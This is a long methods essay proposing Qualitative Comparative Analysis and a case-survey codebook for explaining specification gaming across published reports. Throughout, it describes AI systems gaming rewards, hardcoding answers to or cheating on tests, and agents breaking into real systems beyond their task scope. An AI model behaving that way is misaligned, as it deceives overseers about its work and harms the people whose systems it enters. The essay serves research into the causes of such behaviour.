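# Comparing reports of specification gaming across cases: how to do it and what it can show

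## What specification gaming is and why its causes may work in combination

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. Researchers and companies have published hundreds of instances in blog posts, technical notes that accompany new models and incident databases. Most of these reports describe what one system did on one task, and few people have compared them to find out which features of the system, the task or the scoring caused the behaviour. Social scientists face a similar difficulty when they try to explain revolutions or policy failures from a few dozen well-documented cases. One of the methods they use, Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), might also help explain specification gaming.

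*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual definition: behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks is gaming a specification. A simulated robot arm did the same when it was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block upside down. The learning algorithm worked well, but the task was badly specified. Krakovna and colleagues add that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo at the other. They say no objective test separates the bad solutions from the good, so judging them requires knowing what the designer wanted.

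Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at a reward or score, such as the signal that trains a system or its mark on a test. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does. It sorts the behaviour into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, and in the second, the score is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the system bypass the challenge.

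Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. They proved that if a system may behave in any way, including randomly, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect stand-in for a goal therefore leaves room for gaming in principle. An imperfect score cannot by itself explain why one system games its task and another does not, since both have one.

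### The boat race

Nearly everyone in the field knows the example of the boat race. In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on computer games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a system comes to repeat whatever has raised its score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened in CoastRunners, where most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race well enough, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games.

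The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets in it. It repeatedly turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to knock the targets down just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

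Clark and Amodei attribute the boat's circling to a misspecified reward function. Krakovna and colleagues file the case under reward shaping, which means giving small rewards on the way to the real goal. Both descriptions are fair, but each names one factor among several. The targets reappeared after the boat hit them, three of them were close enough together to circle, and progress earned nothing. The agent also learned from the score, whereas an agent that imitated human players would, as Clark and Amodei point out, have tried to finish. And it had to come across the lagoon by chance. If any one of these factors had been different, the boat might have raced, and we can't tell from the story which of them mattered.

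Collecting more examples of specification gaming does little to show what causes it. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by 2020, and *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on more than three thousand. These collections establish that gaming happens in a great many forms, but they include only cases in which it occurred. Even if all three thousand systems had learned from an automatic score, that would prove little about the cause, because plenty of well-behaved systems learned from automatic scores too. People have little reason to write about an agent that simply wins its race, and Clark and Amodei report nothing about the other games in their benchmark.

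### What the narrative reviews find

Authors who want more than a list usually write a narrative that groups studies under claims and describes the balance of the evidence. A recent example is Rogero (2026), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, published in September by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Rogero finds that the evidence all agrees on some points. For example, exploits have grown more elaborate, from the circling boat to coordinated cyberattacks by agents that were apparently trying to cheat on a test. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models also game *more often*.

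In two of the studies behind that verdict, the answer is mostly yes. In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported tests at the coding company Cursor. The tests used software bugs that people had already fixed in public, so a model with web access could look up the repair and copy it. Jain measured how far each model's score fell when Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's history. On one set of bugs, with each model at its highest effort setting, the score fell by 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The drop grew with each newer Claude model but not with OpenAI's models, as GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

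*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and also found that more capable models generally cheated more. The exception here was Anthropic's family, in which Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It measured reward hacking as the gap between a program's scores on tests the model could see and its scores on hidden tests, and found larger gaps for weaker models.

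A narrative review can present these conflicting results together, but it has no step for working out what differed between the studies. The conflict may come from differences in the available routes to a high score. Every SpecBench task has an honest solution, so extra skill can go into solving it. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, and in Cursor's tests the answer was available on the public web. If capability makes a system better at using whichever route is open, it should reduce gaming on SpecBench and increase it in the other two settings.

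Strong swimmers, for example, presumably drown less often than weak ones in pools, but they might drown more often on a rough coast, because the weak ones stay on the beach. A researcher who studied only pools would disagree with one who studied only coasts about how swimming ability affects drowning, even though both had counted correctly. We would expect this kind of disagreement if a factor mattered only in combination with others.

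The same pattern would also appear if the studies had measured different things, and to some extent they did. Zhao and colleagues argue that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests, so any gap is gaming. But a weak model that honestly tries and builds parts that do not fit together will also show a gap, so incompetence may account for some of SpecBench's "no". Even within Cursor's figures, capability alone does not explain the results. On another set of bugs, the company's own Composer 2.5 had the largest fall, 20.7 points, although it scored well below Opus 4.8.

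So the disagreement fits the idea of joint causes without proving it. Other results also fit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) covers 21 text games with planted loopholes, and a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Rates varied even among loopholes of the same type, because some were easier to find. Exploit rates in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) range from 0 to 13.9 per cent, and two models with a rate of zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, completed more than 85 per cent of their tasks. Drawing on Thaman's work, Rogero adds that a model that does not hack on standard tasks may start hacking on harder variants. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the same literature, declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

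### Necessary, sufficient and neither

"The cause" of an event can refer to several different relations. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) gives the example of HIV infection: everyone with AIDS has the virus, so blocking the virus prevents the disease. A condition is sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. HIV infection is not sufficient for AIDS, because not everyone with the virus develops the disease. Heavy rain is sufficient for a wet lawn but not necessary, since a sprinkler can also wet it.

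An experiment from October 2026 shows that an impossible task is not sufficient on its own to make a model cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written instructions, so that no correct program could pass every test. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, but two Claude models never did. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the instructions took priority over the tests. Seven models made 280 further attempts, and none of them cheated, although the tasks were still impossible.

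Some causes work only in combination. A safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the opening each key contributed. Someone who tried the customer's key alone a hundred times would find an average effect of zero and wrongly conclude that the key does nothing. A result can also come about in several ways, as when either rain or a sprinkler wets a lawn, so no single cause has to be present in every case.

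In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) imagines a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. The experts mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other two would not have produced it without the short-circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself ...". He saw that "necessary" is slightly too strong, since some other ingredient might have filled the same place. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) quotes the later wording from Mackie's 1974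 book, "insufficient but non-redundant part".

On Mackie's account, someone who says that a short-circuit caused a particular fire is usually making four claims: the short-circuit belongs to a set of conditions that together are enough for a fire, it occurred, the rest of the set was present, and no other complete set was. Similarly, the usual explanation of the boat race, that the scoring rule caused the circling, implies a view about what else had to be in place (reappearing targets, an agent that learned from the score). It also implies that nothing else present would have produced the circling anyway. The explanation looks poorly supported because one case cannot settle either point.

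Mackie's idea of a causal field also bears on the dispute about capability. A causal field is the group within which one looks for the difference between cases. "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question because it does not specify that group. Someone asking it may want to know what separates people who catch influenza from everybody else, or why, among people already exposed to the virus, only some fall ill. ImpossibleBench examines capability in a field of impossible tasks and SpecBench in a field of solvable ones, so their answers need not match.

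### Comparing cases as combinations

QCA turns these ideas into a procedure. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in 1987, mainly for studies with more cases than a person can hold in mind but too few for ordinary statistics, roughly 10 to 50. The researcher chooses an outcome and a handful of conditions that might help to produce it, then records which conditions each case has. The cases must include some in which the outcome could have occurred but did not. The researcher then sorts the cases by their combination of conditions in a truth table and sees which combinations go with the outcome. If two combinations differ in only one condition and the outcome occurs with both, that condition makes no difference when combined with the conditions they share, so the researcher drops it from those combinations. The result is a short list of combinations that may each be sufficient for the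 outcome, and the conditions in them may be what Mackie calls INUS conditions. Rubinson and Ragin stress that the method is descriptive. It shows which combinations accompany an outcome, and the researcher still has to go back to the individual cases to work out why.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that applies Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to reports of specification gaming. QCA has been used in research related to AI, but those studies concern people and their tools. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) finds three combinations of circumstances under which students intend to hide their use of AI, and no single necessary condition. *AegisShield* (2025) applies QCA to 15 case studies in threat modelling, the practice of listing how an attacker might harm a computer system.

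Work on AI failures has come close to the idea of joint causes but has not adopted a method for testing it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) traces an agent's immediate error back to how its developers built it and to the tools and information around it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and lists comparison across incidents among the problems still to be worked out. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including reward hacking. They did not model how the properties act together, and they warn that their selection probably favours striking positive findings.

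The closest thing to a precedent is *Deviant Machines* (November 2026), in which Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents of AI agents breaking rules or exceeding their instructions, a wider class than specification gaming. They used an old idea from criminology, that people who badly want a goal and find the legitimate way blocked will improvise if an illegitimate way is available. Both conditions were present in the largest incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the agents' discussion on a shared message board concerned those 198. Exposed credentials were also available to the agents.

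Lemieux and Abouzeid rightly do not claim that a blocked route and an available exploit are together sufficient for specification gaming, though the combination looks sufficient. They chose only disclosed incidents, so they have no cases in which an agent faced the same pressures and behaved properly. Only one of their sources includes the uneventful runs as well, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. Faulty instructions in that evaluation had left some agents with no permitted solution, but other agents with correct instructions did the same things. This is evidence that the faulty instructions were not necessary, but it does not show whether they were ever sufficient.

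A QCA of gaming reports is therefore still a proposal. For now, one can judge it by its separate steps, by related studies that have tried some of them, and by a small invented set of cases worked through by hand. It first needs cases in which a system could have gamed its task but did not, which Lemieux and Abouzeid lacked.

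## Collecting the cases and deciding what counts as one

Nobody has yet built a collection of specification gaming cases in order to compare them. The people who keep the existing collections chose entries to warn colleagues, assess risks or record harm. Almost all the entries are positive cases, in which gaming or something like it occurred. A researcher can still use these collections, but has to know how each entry was chosen.

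### The main collections

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, announced the best-known list in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several people's lists into a spreadsheet of 30 examples, and readers sent in 20 more through a form over the next couple of years. Krakovna includes only clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely surprising or poor, so the list is a fairly clean source of positive cases but doesn't help with doubtful or negative ones. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it, since other people had found and summarised the examples. Anyone who wants to code the examples will need to go back to the original reports.

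One of the lists she drew on came from Joel Lehman and colleagues, who gathered stories from digital evolution that researchers had mostly passed on informally. In digital evolution, a computer breeds programs or simulated creatures over many generations and keeps those that score best. *AI Finds A Way* retells one of these stories, in which experimenters tested each mutant program in isolation and discarded any that replicated faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop replicating when they met the test inputs, and replication rates rose anyway.

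*AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) is a sequel that covers other kinds of machine learning. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. It mostly leaves out staged demonstrations, in which researchers build a situation to see whether a system will misbehave.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By June 2026 it held 44 incidents in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. This definition covers more than specification gaming, since an agent can defy its user without scoring well on anything. METR used a language model to search public documents and kept every incident that the source described individually and in enough detail, which gave 24. Companies shared two more anonymously.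 The other 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, and picked the 18 that seemed most interesting in a quick, ad hoc review. The full set of cheating solutions, together with the honest solutions from the same tests, would make a far better data set than the published selection.

METR also excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. That makes sense for showing that misbehaviour occurs unprompted, but it makes comparison harder, because tests designed to provoke gaming, such as ImpossibleBench, are also where researchers count the runs in which a model did not game the task. Other staged work is less useful for comparison. Anthropic, for instance, has published case studies of models altering records or coaching a human proxy, to make abstract threats concrete. If researchers adjust a scenario like these until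 the behaviour appears, nobody reports the abandoned versions, which are negative cases.

Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. A system card is the technical document that a company publishes with a new model, and each company decides what to include. Some cards contain tests as well as incidents. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes evaluations of reward hacking, which, unlike anecdotes, can supply negative cases.

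Anthropic has also begun to publish reports between system cards. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), groups what the company's models did on real websites and servers into four categories, such as getting round restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form. To avoid identifying the organisations affected, the company leaves out their names and some of the detail. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it also doesn't say how many incidents there were, what share of runs they occurred in, or how many transcripts (records of what a model read and wrote during a run) it reviewed. Some of these incidents may be usable as positive cases, but nobody outside the company can work out how many negative cases there were.

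The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, is by far the largest collection. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 new entries between February and April 2026, which brought the numbering to 1470. The editors accept or reject reports under rules that they keep extending, according to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) defines AI incidents as events that harm individuals or society. Much of the reported specification gaming happens in research and harms nobody, so a collection of harms will tend to miss it. Most of the harms it records, such as gender bias in machine translation, are not specification gaming.

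### Fixing the outcome

Before including any case from these sources, the researcher has to decide what the study will explain. Many of the cases in *AI Finds A Way* don't meet the definition of specification gaming. The poker program Libratus surprised experts with enormous bets, but it was supposed to win at poker and it did. Claude 3 Opus was asked to find one sentence hidden in a pile of documents. It remarked that somebody might be testing it, but it found the sentence as asked.

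Twelve of the 26 anecdotes appear under the heading "Reward Hacking", but the heading doesn't reliably identify specification gaming. One of the twelve is the well-known story in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested hiring the worker, and it is hard to say what score the model was gaming. A later chapter has a clear case, in which an agent in the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent learned to make itself hallucinate on the first level until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, and the scoring code counted that as success. On a strict reading, about 15 of the 26 anecdotes are specification gaming, and a few more are debatable.

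The incidents from METR and Anthropic need the same treatment. An agent that breaks into a server to get the answer to a scored question has gamed the question, but a break-in that gains the agent nothing is a different, possibly worse, kind of behavior.

Failed attempts are harder to classify. METR thinks its tests probably contained further attempts to cheat that failed. These do not meet the definition, because they did not score well, but it would be unreasonable to count them as good behaviour. The simplest solution is to record attempts and successes separately, and to decide before looking at any results which the study will explain.

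### Fixing the population

A negative case is one in which gaming could have occurred but did not. Pocket calculators don't qualify, because they can't game a task. If a researcher included many of them anyway, almost any feature they lack would look like a cause of gaming. The study therefore needs a written description of the systems and tasks in which gaming was possible, which is roughly what Mackie meant by a causal field.

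Requiring only that gaming be possible in principle is too loose a test, because Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect score leaves room for it. A stricter rule would admit a task only if some system is known to have gamed it. The NetHack task meets this rule and also supplies negative cases, since earlier algorithms had attempted it without finding the trick. An OpenAI project in Minecraft supplies a more closely matched pair of cases, two agents that differed in little except their earlier training. Researchers gave both the same reward for crafting items. The agent that had first learned from a broad range of human play found a way to collect the reward without crafting anything. The other, which had learned only from the opening minutes of human games, did not.

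A study cannot show whether a condition matters if every case has to meet it. The stricter rule admits only tasks with a known loophole, so a study that uses it cannot show whether loopholes matter. For example, an agent playing Pokémon Red received a reward for seeing new screens, and it stayed in the first town watching the animated water and flowers. After its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent explored the map. The stricter rule would exclude the repaired game because nobody has shown another way to game it. A researcher who wants to know whether loopholes matter should include the repaired game, along with any other system that pursues an automatic score and has enough freedom of action to do so in more than one way.

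A negative case also needs evidence that somebody checked for specification gaming. The NetHack agent's success rate of 40 per cent was unprecedented, and the researchers found out why only when they examined its behaviour. When agents learning to fight small battles in StarCraft II earned rising rewards, the researchers assumed that training was going well. But the agents had learned to leave the area in which the learning system controlled them, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. If either team had published only the scores, its agents would have appeared to be doing the task as intended.

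A thorough search for cases can involve millions of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, fewer than 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and a second pass found no further incident as severe as the four. The other 470 million or so are poor negative cases, since a model with no internet connection could not have broken into anyone's systems. Even the 9.2 million are negative only for incidents of that severity, since Anthropic reported milder ones in October.

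### Choosing the unit

Millions of transcripts can contain far fewer cases. The smallest unit a researcher might count as a case is the episode, or single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In nine of them, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Counting each run as a case would give 43 cases, but they all share the same model and exercise, so no feature of either can explain why nine runs went wrong and 34 did not.

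The largest unit, the whole system, hides too much. A single verdict on each model would average over the differences between settings in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which are what the study is meant to explain.

The most useful unit, which lies between these, is one system on one task under one way of scoring. The institute's 43 runs then count as one case, with unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of them. The 10 in 122 runs that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite appear to come from the same testing. If they do, only one of the 79 runs outside Anthropic's count contained such an episode, and a pooled rate of 8 per cent would hide a large difference, perhaps between models.

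A good working rule is to split a case wherever there is a change in a feature that the study will code. A study of impossible tasks, for example, should count the 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident separately from the other 700. The rule also applies to the system. The institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards against hacking switched off, and testing it with them on would be a different case.

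*AI Finds A Way* has two stories about the same StarCraft II benchmark, which count as two cases, despite looking like duplicates, because the scoring differed. In one, the designers gave no extra rewards along the way, and the agents ran out of bounds. In the other, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, and the agents let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage them again.

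Published incidents follow no such rule. One of the four in Anthropic's September assessment was an attack by Claude Opus 4.7 on a real company's website. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the attack extended over four separate runs.

### Merging duplicates

The boat race appears in at least five places: OpenAI's original post, Krakovna's list, the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way* and the AI Incident Database. All five trace back to the same experiment, in which a learning agent played CoastRunners and was scored by the game's own points, so they count as one case.

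The copies disagree. *AI Finds A Way* describes CoastRunners as an Atari game and associates it with a standard set of Atari games for testing agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* places the experiment in Universe, a software platform that OpenAI had just started using, and the opening of OpenAI's post supports that. But the database entry is inconsistent about the date, giving 22 December 2016 in one field and 21 December in another, and an automatic classifier has filed the incident as occurring after deployment, although it was a research experiment. Someone who coded each copy separately could count one case as several, with different platforms, dates and stages of development. When merging copies, it is safest to code from the earliest first-hand account and to use later ones only where the people involved have added something.

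Other duplicates are less famous. An agent that learned to play inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom found movements that stopped the monsters from firing. It appears in both the discussion of Krakovna's list and *AI Finds A Way*. Three of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment had already appeared in a report in July. They appear again in the OECD's incident monitor as a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). A researcher who combined METR's collection with Anthropic's system cards would count 21 incidents twice. Nobody outside METR can check whether its two anonymous incidents also appear elsewhere, so there is good reason to leave them out.

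The AI Incident Database classes an incident as a "variant" of an earlier one if the two have the same causes, harms and AI system. That rule may suit a catalogue, but a study of causes cannot use it, because the researcher would have to know the causes before starting. It would also discard useful evidence, since the same model gaming two different tasks under the same conditions should count as two cases that support each other. Only reports of the same runs should be merged. Some of these decisions will still be doubtful, since Paeth and colleagues found that certain patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous and that some uncertainty in the reports is unavoidable. The researcher should record each doubtful merger so that someone else can undo it.

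Researchers who merge reports should keep a record of where each one came from. For each case, they should note who ran the system, who wrote the account, how the writer came across the behaviour and whether anyone else examined the evidence. The UK institute published its own report on Mythos 5 in August, and Anthropic's assessment came out in October alongside an independent one. For the October report on unintended actions, by contrast, Anthropic investigated its own product and wrote the account. Recording these details lets researchers later repeat the analysis without certain cases, such as those a company reported about its own model.

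### Evolved creatures and language-model agents

An evolved circuit and a 2026 coding agent can both meet the definition of specification gaming, but they may not belong in the same comparison. In digital evolution, variants arise at random, the computer keeps the ones that score best, and an exploit builds up over generations without any individual working it out. A language-model agent can find an exploit within one run, after its training has ended, and it can read instructions. Ozer and Nti stopped their models from cheating with a sentence that a circuit could not have read. So a condition such as "the instructions rule this out" doesn't apply to the evolved cases, and "selected or trained by an automatic score" is true of all of them.

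*AI Finds A Way* argues for treating cases from different methods together, because similar exploits recur across methods. An evolutionary algorithm flipped a six-legged robot upside down so that it could move without its feet touching the ground. Years later, a method that combines reinforcement learning with a search for novelty produced a simulated humanoid that fell over and slid along on its hips. The two exploits are strikingly similar, but they could still have different causes.

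Still, splitting the cases by type of system can hide causes that different systems share. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady wave. They deliberately withheld capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the rhythm. The resulting circuit scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The usual solution was unavailable but another was possible, which is very close to the combination that Lemieux and Abouzeid saw in language-model agents. A circuit has no representation of rules and isn't trained on text about people who cheat. If the combination leads to gaming in circuits as well as in language models, the explanation cannot depend on anything peculiar to language models, and a study of language models alone could not show that. Splitting the cases also leaves more combinations of conditions with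 no cases.

A reasonable compromise is to analyse the language-model agents by themselves, then code the older cases on the conditions that apply to both groups and see whether the same combinations appear. A few systems, such as DeepMind's FunSearch, will not fit neatly into either group. FunSearch has a language model write programs and an evolutionary procedure choose among them, and its makers saw it exploit its scoring code in several ways.

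### A checklist for admitting a report

A researcher can put the following questions to each report, in this order.

1. Does it identify the system, the task and the way of scoring? If one is missing and the people involved cannot supply it, reject the report.
2. Is there evidence of what the designer wanted, preferably from before the behaviour came to light? Without it, nobody can tell gaming from an unexpected success.
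3. Does the case fall within the written description of the population? Apply the description in the same way to positive and negative cases.
4. Did somebody examine the behaviour itself? A high score, or the absence of a complaint, does not make a negative case.
5. How many runs were there, and in how many did the system game the task? If the report gives only a single episode, admit it as "at least once" and leave the rate blank.
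6. Does it describe runs that are already in the study under another name? If so, attach it to the existing case.
7. Who reported it, how did they find it, and did they set out to provoke it? Record the answers even if they seem unimportant.
8. Does it concern an evolved system, one trained by reinforcement learning on a single task, or a language-model agent? Mark hybrids as hybrids.

Rejected reports should go into a separate list with the reason for each rejection, so that a critic who would have used different criteria can add them back and rerun the comparison.

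## Coding uneven reports into comparable records

A report included in the comparison may be one paragraph of a blog post or a long section of a system card, and its writer chose what to describe. To make the cases comparable, trained readers, known as coders, use the written accounts to answer the same questions about each case. Social scientists call this method a case survey.

### How a case survey works

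Jurisch, Wolf and Krcmar (2013), in *Using the Case Survey Method for Synthesizing Case Study Evidence*, describe the procedure for information systems research. The researcher writes the questions, tests them on a few cases and simplifies any that coders answer inconsistently. At least two trained coders, and ideally three, then read every case and answer every question, preferably without knowing what the researcher expects to find. The researcher usually converts the answers into numbers and analyses them statistically. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) requires the same coded answers but compares cases by their combinations of answers.

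Coding takes a long time. In Jurisch and colleagues' survey of 129 case studies, each coder needed about three and a half hours per case, or roughly 450 hours in all. But those coders had 125 items to fill in, and far fewer could be enough for a study of gaming. Jurisch's team also advises recording more detail than the analysis needs, because a researcher can later merge five grades into three but can't do the reverse.

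For *SoK*, May, Krüger and Leich (2024) surveyed AI incidents that threatened safety or security. They merged four public databases with about 2,400 entries in total. Removing entries outside the topic or the years 2014 to 2023 left 648, deleting duplicates left 442, and a closer reading left 240. For each incident they recorded the same details, such as the year, the system's name and purpose, the technology, the harm, and whether misuse or the system's own misbehaviour caused the trouble. Because the records had a common form, they could count patterns across incidents. Misbehaviour accounted for 123 of the 132 incidents that concerned safety alone, but half of the 62 that concerned security alone.

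The survey also has gaps that would undermine a study of causes. May and colleagues could not identify the system in 60 of the 240 incidents. They found no specific harm recorded for 38 of the 62 security incidents, and they suspect that sources often leave out harms for legal reasons. The first author did most of the classifying alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have classified the incidents the same way. Melegati and Wang (2020), in *Case Survey Studies in Software Engineering Research*, examined 12 studies that claimed to use the case survey method and found that they had not applied it consistently.

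### A codebook for gaming reports

A codebook is a written list of questions with rules for answering them. The short one below is for language-model agents. Its first three conditions come from existing explanations of gaming, and whoever sets the task can often change the other three.

| Condition | Question | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed grader (G) | Could the system see or change the tests, the scorer or the answer key? | File permissions, a description of the set-up, or a transcript showing what the system could reach |
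| Blocked task (B) | Was the intended solution impossible or beyond the system's reach? | A contradiction in the task, or the results of honest attempts by the same system or a similar one |
| Score-trained (T) | Did the developers train the system by reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks? | The developers' own account of the training |
| Explicit prohibition | Did the instructions rule out the exploit? | The full wording of the instructions |
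| Length of task | How long would a skilled person need? | Timings of people doing the task, or an estimate from before the run |
| Human review | Did the procedure include a person examining the work before accepting it? | A description of the procedure |

Most reports will be easy to code on most of these questions. The codebook needs rules for the hard cases, so that two coders resolve the same difficulty in the same way.

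Cursor's tests are a borderline case for the exposed grader. They are coded "present" because the models could reach the published repairs on the web, and these worked as an answer key. Knowing how the score works is not enough for a "present" code, since nearly every test with published marking criteria would then count as exposed. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation letter scored partly on how many positive words it contains, which a model games by piling on superlatives. This case is coded "absent", even if the instructions mention the word count, because the model cannot read or alter the program that does the counting.

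It is harder to judge whether a task was blocked when nobody has proved it impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident can count as blocked because capable systems had tried and failed to solve them, though a later model might solve some. A system may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so if the cheating is the only evidence that the task was difficult, the coder should record the answer as unknown.

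Many chatbots are trained partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the predictions become the reward. A program calculates that reward, but the reward estimates human preference and does not check whether a task was done. This codebook therefore marks the score-trained condition "absent" when a model was trained on human feedback alone. Another researcher could reasonably decide otherwise, but would have to apply that decision to every case.

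Ozer and Nti added a sentence to their impossible tasks that gave the instructions priority over the tests. This is a borderline case of explicit prohibition. The sentence did not directly forbid anything, but a model that followed the tests against the instructions would have disobeyed it, so it counts as "present". A general request to be honest does not count. Coders can make these rulings more fairly if they don't know the outcome. A coder who has read that the cheating stopped will be more inclined to see a prohibition than one who has read that it continued. One remedy is for one person to copy out the description of the set-up and another to code the conditions from the copy.

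Length means the length of the task, not how long the agent's run took. An agent can spend hours stuck on a small bug, and coding those hours as length would make a blocked task look like a long one.

Human review is also easy to confuse with later discovery. METR's staff found the cheating in their tests by examining the solutions, which counts as discovery rather than review. Approval by a user who accepts everything without looking does not count as review either. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) includes a coding session with such a user in TRACE, its collection of 517 artificial transcripts.

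*Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research* (2024) warns that case surveys tempt people to form a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction. It recommends publishing the hypotheses beforehand. A researcher studying gaming could publish the codebook at the same time. Coding the first few reports will probably expose bad rules, which the researcher can safely change as long as they record each change and recode the earlier cases.

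### Conditions to leave out

A seventh condition, "the score differed from the intent", would restate the definition of specification gaming if it means that the system scored well in this run without doing what the designer wanted. It would then be present in every positive case and absent from every negative one, so it would look like a perfect cause in the analysis without explaining why the gaming happened.

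The condition could also mean that the score was *capable* of differing from the intent. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is true of almost any imperfect score, so this reading could not help distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

A quick test is whether someone could have answered the question before the run began. "Could the system edit the test file?" passes. "Did the system find a loophole?" and "Did the designers overlook something?" fail because people usually infer the answers from the gaming itself.

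Most existing labels for reward hacking are also poorly suited to coding conditions, because they describe what the system did. Quan and colleagues combined 92,761 rows from eleven public data sets and sorted the behaviour into six kinds, such as tampering with the reward and hardcoding the expected answers. These labels are useful for coding the outcome. The accompanying details are more promising for coding conditions, since they include which model produced each response, whether it used tools over several turns, whether researchers had deliberately elicited the behaviour and how the label was verified. There is no field for whether an honest solution existed, so a coder would have to work that out from the tasks.

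### Crisp and fuzzy scores

Calibration turns the answers into scores from 0 to 1. A crisp score can only be 0 or 1. For the exposed grader, a system scores 1 if it could see or change its tests, scorer or answer key, and 0 otherwise.

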